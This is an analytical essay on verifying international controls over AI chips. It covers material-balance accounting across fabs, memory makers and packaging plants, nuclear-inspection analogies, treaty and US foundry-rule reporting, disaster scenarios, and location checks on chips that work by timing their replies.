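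The objection is therefore a good reason not to define an AI chip by its HBM or to rely on HBM alone, but a weaker reason to give up on factories as a point of control. Chips like the LP30 still need logic dies from a fab, and they need 2,000 of them to run the same model, compared with the 8 in four Rubin GPUs. That makes them a poor way around HBM limits for a country short of advanced wafers. But a chip without HBM may not need CoWoS either, so inspectors who watched only memory and packaging plants could miss both the chip and the company making it.

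### Controls that push others to build their own chain

A country shut out by a group of allies has a strong incentive to build its own supply chain, and the controls weaken as it succeeds. China is trying to do this, but its progress varies by type of machine. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, found Chinese companies strong in etching and in depositing thin films, but aiming to make only five DUV lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

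Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that China began producing its own immersion DUV machines, the better kind, in 2026. In 2021, Khan had described a Shanghai company's plan to introduce one soon, so going from plan to production took about five years. Khan expected that machine to process less than a third as many wafers as the best foreign ones. If the same is true of the five machines a year, they add only about 1 percent as much capacity as ASML's 130.

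EUV is further off. In October, a Shanghai startup unveiled a 15-watt EUV light source, while chipmakers' machines use sources of several hundred watts. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, put the startup's light source three to five years from mass production, and it is only one part of the machine. Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, was similarly cautious.

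China's own export bans gave the allies, too, a reason to build replacements. After China briefly restricted rare-earth metals in 2010, its share of world mining fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018, according to Khan. But it still had 69 percent of mining in 2025 and about 90 percent of processing, according to Akimitsu. Khan expected gallium producers elsewhere to expand if China restricted it, but the last of them had stopped production by 2025, and China's share reached about 99 percent. Besides a motive, building a replacement takes many years of funding, which China's government has been much more willing to provide for chips than Western governments were for gallium.

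The objection is correct, but the time China needs to build a separate chain matters a great deal. Controls on EUV machines may remain effective into the early 2030s, while those on HBM could weaken sooner. Governments could use that time to negotiate an agreement that includes China. This would reduce its motive to build a separate chain and bring in Chinese fabs, which the allies cannot control from outside. Khan suggested a smaller concession: restricting machines but letting China buy most chips for peaceful commercial use. That would also leave Chinese chip designers with a less protected market. But a chip sold for commercial use can train a military model, so sellers would have to know what happened to it after the sale.

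### When the one plant fails

Suppose governments agreed that every AI chip had to pass through TSMC's packaging plants, where inspectors could check the customer. If an earthquake closed the plants, no chips would escape control at first, because no new ones would be produced. But buyers looking for replacements would press governments to approve other packagers quickly, and large orders would then go to plants with no inspectors. Governments tend to give in to that kind of pressure. The Dutch minister, for example, suspended the Nexperia order after 50 days, largely to get car parts moving again.

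Governments can prepare for this by approving backup plants in advance and putting inspectors in them while they are still small. They should also store copies of the records in another country. Spreading production makes control harder, however. With three equal packagers in three countries, an accident at one would stop a third of the output instead of nearly all of it, but three governments would have to enforce the rules, and a buyer refused by one could look for weaker enforcement in the others.

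Using a second node helps only if the same event can't stop both. TSMC's leading fabs and its packaging plants are mostly in Taiwan, so a blockade could close both. HBM plants in South Korea would stay open, so pairing either node with HBM is better than pairing the two with each other. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue more generally in *Verification for International AI Governance* that every method of checking an AI agreement has flaws, so governments often need several that make up for one another's weaknesses.

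A plant can run perfectly and still fail to control who gets its chips, as TSMC's did with the dies that reached Huawei. This failure seems more likely than a great earthquake. A backup plant with the same customer information would probably have made the same mistake, so a separate check is more useful, such as a laboratory that regularly buys and opens finished chips, as TechInsights did in this case.

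If a war destroyed Taiwan's chip plants, no backup could replace them within months. Few new AI chips would be made, so governments would have to focus on controlling those that already exist. Most of those are in buildings that Epoch AI could not identify.

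## Counting AI chips from factory records

A government that wants to control the AI chips that already exist has to know how many there are. Almost every leading AI chip came from a handful of companies that keep detailed records of what they make, so checking those records would be faster than searching for chips building by building. Inspectors could compare one company's records with another's, much as nuclear inspectors check declared stocks of uranium and plutonium. If a packaging plant left some chips out of its records, the dies and memory that went into them would still appear in its suppliers' records.

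### How the balance works

Nuclear inspectors calculate a quantity called material unaccounted for. The US Department of Energy defines it as the stock that the books imply minus the stock that someone actually finds:

**Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock**

In a plant that handles uranium as a powder or liquid, the recorded and measured amounts hardly ever match exactly, because every measurement has some error. Wafers, memory stacks and finished chips can be counted, so a chip plant's records should match its stock exactly, and any difference means that someone has made a mistake or taken something. Chip inspectors could therefore demand much more exact records than nuclear inspectors often can.

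They could also compare plants. The formulas that Epoch AI uses to estimate components, turned round and extended to stocks, give several ways to calculate how many chips passed their tests. Yield here means the share of dies or packages that work:

- **From logic:** (wafers finished × dies per wafer × die yield − growth in die stock) ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield
- **From memory:** (HBM stacks delivered − growth in HBM stock) ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield
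- **From packaging:** packaging wafers processed × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- **From servers:** chips in servers shipped + growth in the stock of finished chips

The number of wafers finished equals the number started, minus the number scrapped and any increase in the number still in the fab. If all the records are complete, the four answers should match.

Suppose a plant packages a chip like Nvidia's Blackwell, with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, and 2 percent of its packages fail. These are the invented records for one quarter:

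| Record | Quantity | Packages that it implies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fab: 6,600 wafers with 50 working dies each, minus 2,000 dies added to stock | 328,000 dies | 164,000 |
| Memory makers: 1,320,000 stacks, minus 8,000 added to stock | 1,312,000 stacks | 164,000 |
| Packaging plant: 10,000 wafers with 16 packages each | 160,000 packages | 160,000 |
| Server makers: 19,000 servers with eight chips each, plus 4,800 chips added to stock | 156,800 chips | 160,000 |

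The packaging plant's figures match the server makers', but its suppliers delivered parts for 4,000 more packages than its recorded output and remaining stock account for. If the plant began the quarter with 100,000 HBM stacks and ended it with 108,000, then (100,000 + 1,320,000 − 1,280,000) − 108,000 = 32,000 stacks are unaccounted for. The dies and stacks are missing in exactly the ratio that a chip needs, so the plant probably made 4,000 undeclared chips or threw away failed ones without recording them. If only memory were missing, an unrecorded sale of HBM would be more likely.

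Anyone hiding chips would therefore try to record them as waste. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants, uses the term "MUF tuners" for unverified declared losses, which an operator could adjust until the records balance. The largest such entry in chipmaking is the logic die yield, which Epoch AI puts at 50 to 85 percent. If the fab in the example got 53 working dies from each wafer but declared 50, it could hide 19,800 dies, enough for 9,900 chips. Packaging yields are higher and vary less, and understating them by one percentage point would hide only 1,600 chips.

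The hidden dies would still need 79,200 HBM stacks, which the memory makers would have recorded. Those records wouldn't help with chips that don't use HBM, such as Nvidia's LP30, so inspectors would have to check the fab's yield claims for those chips directly.

Records are a strong check on each other only if different companies keep them. TSMC makes most leading logic dies and also packages them, so it could alter both the die and packaging records. The three memory makers are the best independent source. Substrate makers such as Ibiden could also be an independent source, because every package needs one substrate.

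Inspectors also have to look at some of the chips themselves. The IAEA calculates how many items to check from the number in store (N), the number whose absence would matter (D) and the acceptable chance of missing the problem (β):

**Items to check = N × (1 − β^(1/D))**

An inspector can detect a large theft of chips by checking a small random sample, but detecting a small theft takes a much larger one. Suppose a warehouse should hold 100,000 chips and the inspector accepts a 10 percent chance of missing the theft. Detecting the loss of 1,000 chips then requires checking 230 at random, while detecting the loss of 16 requires checking about 13,400.

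### Why estimates from outside are too rough

Epoch AI estimated the CoWoS supply for chips sold in 2025 at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Assuming 15 packages per wafer for illustration, the 45,000-wafer difference would amount to 675,000 AI chips.

The number of packages depends on the size of the interposer, the layer under the dies and memory. *TSMC to build massive chips twice the size of today's largest chips* puts the largest area that a lithography machine can expose at once at 858 square millimeters, and the limit for the type of package used in AMD's MI300X and Nvidia's B200 at 2,831. TechSearch International (2025) expected Nvidia's later Rubin Ultra to need an interposer 5.5 times the exposure area. For the H200, one die near the exposure limit and six HBM stacks of 11 by 11 millimeters take up about 1,580 square millimeters, or 1,740 with a tenth more for gaps. If the interposers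 are square and the outer 3 millimeters of the wafer are unusable, these sizes give:

| Chip | Interposer area (mm²) | Packages per wafer | Chips on 45,000 wafers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H200 | 1,580–1,740 | 26–30 | 1.17–1.35 million |
| B200 and MI300X | Up to 2,831 | 16 | 720,000 |
| Rubin Ultra | About 4,700 | 9 | 405,000 |

The figure of 15 was therefore about right for a B200 but much too low for an H200. If half of the 45,000 wafers carried B200s and the other half carried H200s, the gap would be about a million chips. Rubin Ultra, which did not exist in 2025, shows that as packages grow, the same error in wafers will mean fewer but more powerful chips.

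An error this large would make an agreement impossible to verify. The 720,000 B200s would be enough for about 350 clusters the size DeepSeek used. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require monitoring any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. One wafer of B200s exceeds that limit, because it holds 16 chips, each faster than an H100.

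The wafer range is only one source of error. It describes TSMC's packaging capacity, which may be more than TSMC actually packaged. Unsold chips also complicate estimates based on sales. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. It also estimates from a $1.9 billion write-down that in April 2025 US export restrictions left Nvidia with another 600,000 to 700,000 H20s it could not sell. Epoch AI added both groups to its production figures but had to assume when Nvidia had made them.

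Outside analysts disagree even about ordinary wafers. Epoch AI estimated that TSMC shipped 244,000 wafers of its 3-nanometer generation in the first quarter of 2025, 13 percent more than the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated. By the fourth quarter, the difference was 4 percent. That is good agreement for analysts who see only public figures, and close enough to help show which input is scarce, but the difference was still 15,000 wafers.

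Most of these figures don't need to be estimated, because packaging plants record how many wafers they process, how many packages each wafer holds, how many packages fail and when each batch moves. For instance, Epoch AI assumed that 70 percent of Nvidia's unfinished chips had already reached packaging, after assuming half in its earlier study, but an inspector at the plant could look up the actual share.

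### What the proposals would record

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. They found that seven include a register of chip locations and six include tracking of chip production, but only three include fab inspections.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes the most detailed factory checks, to show that they are possible rather than to recommend them. Governments would declare their AI chips, each with a unique identifier, and the machines that make them. Inspectors could put meters on the machines or their power supply, check the building for secret rooms and undeclared machines, and monitor purchases of materials. They could also guard the exits, as American and Soviet monitors did at each other's missile factories. These methods had a good record in nuclear arms control, where the strongest systems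 had no known major failures.

Guarding exits would be harder at a chip plant than at a missile plant. American and Soviet monitors had to inspect only vehicles and containers large enough to hold a missile. A Blackwell package measures 70 by 76 millimeters, according to TechSearch International. Sixteen would fit in a briefcase, so guards would have to search people as well as trucks.

Scher and Thiergart propose tracking each new chip from the fab to a data center and registering its owner and location. They counted fewer than 20 fabs that make such chips, while the world had about 500 data centers larger than 10 megawatts, most without AI chips. A cluster of 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes use, so a government could hide one fairly easily if it had the chips.

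The draft treaty would cover the most steps. Its monitors would track chips from the manufacture of logic dies and HBM through testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation. Any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Owners would give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The treaty's executive council could also limit annual production so that no country could build up enough capacity to leave the agreement and race ahead of the others.

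The United States already has a narrower system in force, built on the presumption that an advanced logic die is a restricted AI chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a fab can overcome this presumption if the designer is on an approved list or if an approved packaging company attests to the finished chip's transistor count. The fab can also overcome it for "authorized" designers, which are companies from Taiwan and certain partner countries that agree to let the fab report on them. Every quarter the fab must send the bureau each authorized designer's name and address, the answers to a set of vetting questions, and the names and quantities of the products sold.

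The foundry rule makes it harder for a front company to order AI chips, but the reports it requires are a poor basis for counting them. Fabs don't have to report on approved designers. The first 33 on the approved list included Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, and Amazon, which together design most of the world's AI chips, so the reports leave those chips out. The reports have covered even less since April 2026, because a designer now has to apply for the approved list to count as authorized, and it loses that status 180 days after applying.

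| Proposal or rule | What it records | Who sees the records |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | Chips and chipmaking machines, factory output, destroyed chips | An international organization and its inspectors |
| Scher and Thiergart | Every new chip, its owner and its location | A central regulator and international inspectors |
| Draft treaty | HBM, logic, testing, packaging, assembly, sale and installation | A technical body set up by the member countries |
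| Foundry rule | Certain designers and the quantities sold to them | The US government |

A national rule is also easier to change than a treaty. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the foundry rule amended two license exceptions from the wider AI Diffusion Rule, which the bureau began to rescind in May 2025, four months after announcing it. However, the foundry rule already exists, and extending its reports to the approved designers would take a new regulation but no negotiations with China. Samsung and TSMC would already know how to file the reports. The extended reports would still be the fabs' own figures, with no scrap, memory or packaging records to check them against.

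### Trade secrets

A fab's yield reveals its costs and how far ahead of its rivals it is. The balance requires both the yield and each customer's orders, and TSMC withheld the orders from the Commerce Department in 2021. Contracts can also forbid a fab from analyzing its customers' design files. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives this as one reason for relying on process generation and transistor counts. Another is that a design file doesn't always show how well the finished chip will perform.

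Inspectors can count chips without seeing the full design. They need to know how many dies and stacks go into a product, how many packages fit on a wafer, and how many of each the plant made, scrapped and shipped. They could read the yields on site and take away only the final balance. If it was zero, other governments would learn the number of chips but nothing about how TSMC made them. Otherwise, inspectors would need permission to examine the underlying records more closely.

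Baker found that governments accepted comparable intrusions in nuclear agreements. Inspected countries escorted the inspectors, controlled their travel and checked their equipment, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based. But those inspectors did not need to see much of the valuable research behind the missiles and centrifuges. China wants to copy TSMC's manufacturing process, so Taiwan would have good reason to refuse Chinese inspectors. China might not trust a count that only Americans and Taiwanese had checked. The hope in the draft treaty is that Taiwan would declare itself bound by the agreement and open to inspection without formally joining, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The draft does not specify how inspectors would monitor chip production.

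Cost is a smaller obstacle. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, according to Baker. That is about 0.3 percent of the $52 billion that the four largest US designers spent on chip components in 2025.

### Chips made before the count began

Factory records show how many chips are added to the world's stock, but inspectors also need to know how many already existed when counting began. The draft treaty would give governments 120 days to register every group of chips above its limit, with types, quantities, locations and serial numbers where available. Governments would then update the register every 90 days. Inspectors could add up the factories' old shipment records and ask where any unregistered chips had gone. Many would turn out to be broken or resold, and others would belong to small owners who don't have to register them. The old records would therefore help inspectors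 decide where to search, but wouldn't give an exact count of hidden chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if production tracking worked perfectly, governments would have to do this search only once, because no new chips could join the hidden ones. The draft treaty argues that old chips still matter, even though they wear out and new ones soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips and not on their share of the total. It also cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls threefold every year. At that rate, if half of a hidden stock failed within three years, the other half could do what would have taken about 13 times the original stock at the start (27 ÷ 2).

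### Undeclared production

Complete records from every declared chip plant would not reveal an undeclared one. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem in Iraq, which came close to making nuclear weapons in secret facilities while the IAEA was checking the declared ones. Governments then gave the agency wider powers to visit undeclared sites, but it still depends on others to find them. Baker found that in three of the four countries where the agency investigated such facilities, it had learned of them mainly from intelligence agencies.

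A secret fab for leading AI chips is much less likely than a secret nuclear plant. Koopmanschap and Barten consider one infeasible today because of its size and complexity, and ASML would know if one of its EUV machines had gone to an unknown buyer. They expect this protection to weaken as less advanced chips become enough for dangerous uses, though a fab would still be easier to find than the data center that used its chips. Scher and Thiergart add that very capable AI systems might one day find new ways to make chips outside the present supply chain.

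For now, known fabs that inspectors cannot enter are a greater problem. The locations of SMIC's fabs are known, but inspectors cannot check how many wafers they process without China's consent. The draft treaty would bar members from selling chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. This would limit SMIC's growth, but other governments would still have to estimate its output from outside, with the same errors as other such estimates.

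A declared fab could also make more chips than it reports. Photomasks might be better evidence of this than gas purchases, because each chip design needs its own set. An inspector could compare the masks in the building with the list of declared products, then use the machine logs to check how many wafers the fab had printed with each set.

A packaging line would be easier to hide than a fab, but it would still need dies and HBM, so the suppliers' records would show that parts had gone missing even if nobody found the line.

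### Records after a disaster

An earthquake or fire upsets several parts of the balance at once. It ruins wafers that the fab had already recorded, keeps inspectors out, sends work to unfamiliar plants and may destroy the records.

Scrap is the easiest of these to exploit. The highest press estimate is that TSMC scrapped 20,000 wafers after the January 2025 earthquake. If a tenth of those were for AI chips, they represented about 50,000 chips, assuming 50 working dies per wafer and two dies per chip. There is no sign that TSMC diverted any, but an inspector would have had only the company's word that the wafers were broken. The IAEA's concern about unverified losses is especially relevant here because a large loss does not look suspicious after an earthquake.

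Under the draft treaty, monitors would count a broken finished chip as a working one until they had certified its destruction. Governments could apply the same rule to wafers. The fab would read each broken wafer's identity number, put the pieces in a sealed container and restart production without waiting for an inspector. This would slow the cleanup slightly, but a fab under pressure from its customers would probably accept it more readily than a ban on removing debris.

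Emergency suppliers are harder to prepare for, because nobody knows in advance which plants will take over the work. The United States has a starting list in its foundry rule, which named 24 approved packaging companies, including Amkor, ASE, Intel and Samsung. Before one of them received its first emergency delivery, inspectors would count the dies, memory and finished chips it already held. They could then compare every shipment that the damaged plant's customers recorded with what the new plant received. For countable items, any difference would need an explanation.

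The draft treaty allows emergency transfers of chips without the usual notice, as long as the owner reports them as soon as practicable and monitors verify them afterward. A government could abuse this exception by calling an ordinary shipment an emergency. A short deadline for verification would reduce the risk, since an owner can easily show an inspector chips that arrived where the owner said they would.

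If a plant loses its only records, its suppliers' records can still set an upper limit on what it made. Suppose a packaging plant held 20,000 finished chips and 60,000 HBM stacks at the last verified count. Memory makers then delivered 400,000 more stacks before a fire destroyed the plant. At eight stacks per chip, the plant could have had at most 20,000 + 460,000 ÷ 8 = 77,500 chips. If server makers received 45,000, no more than 32,500 can be missing. Inspectors could lower that figure by recovering chips and memory from the ruins. The uncertain amount would also be smaller if they had checked the plant more often before the fire.

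A war would damage the records much more than an earthquake would. Several plants and their suppliers could fail together, and an occupying army could take both the chips and the records. Copies kept abroad would show which chips existed before the fighting, but not who had them afterward.

### Checking where chips go after sale

Factory records end when a chip leaves the last plant that keeps them. A location check could then show whether the chip has stayed in the country where its owner declared it. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret digital key, and the server measures how long this takes:

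**Greatest possible distance = signal speed × response time ÷ 2**

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,000 kilometers of it. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip in Beijing, about 4,300 kilometers away, could not reply over fiber in less than 43 milliseconds. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it look closer. Timing replies would have been useful in a case like Megaspeed's, where investigators wanted to know whether chips had left Southeast Asia. It could not distinguish a data center in Singapore from one just across the border in Malaysia.

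The secret key is the weak point, because someone who extracted it could put it in another device in Malaysia, which would answer for a chip that was in China. Scher and Thiergart note that the H100 has such a key but doubt that it would withstand an attack by a capable government. In 2024 they thought secure chips were at least two years away, and a year later the draft treaty reported no significant progress. They also describe a separate secure processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip. It might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips, which someone would first have to find.

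Location checks and factory records can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A server can't detect a missing reply from a chip it has no record of, but a factory register would list the serial number of every chip that should reply. The register becomes outdated as owners resell and move their chips, and regular replies would reveal many of those changes without an inspection.
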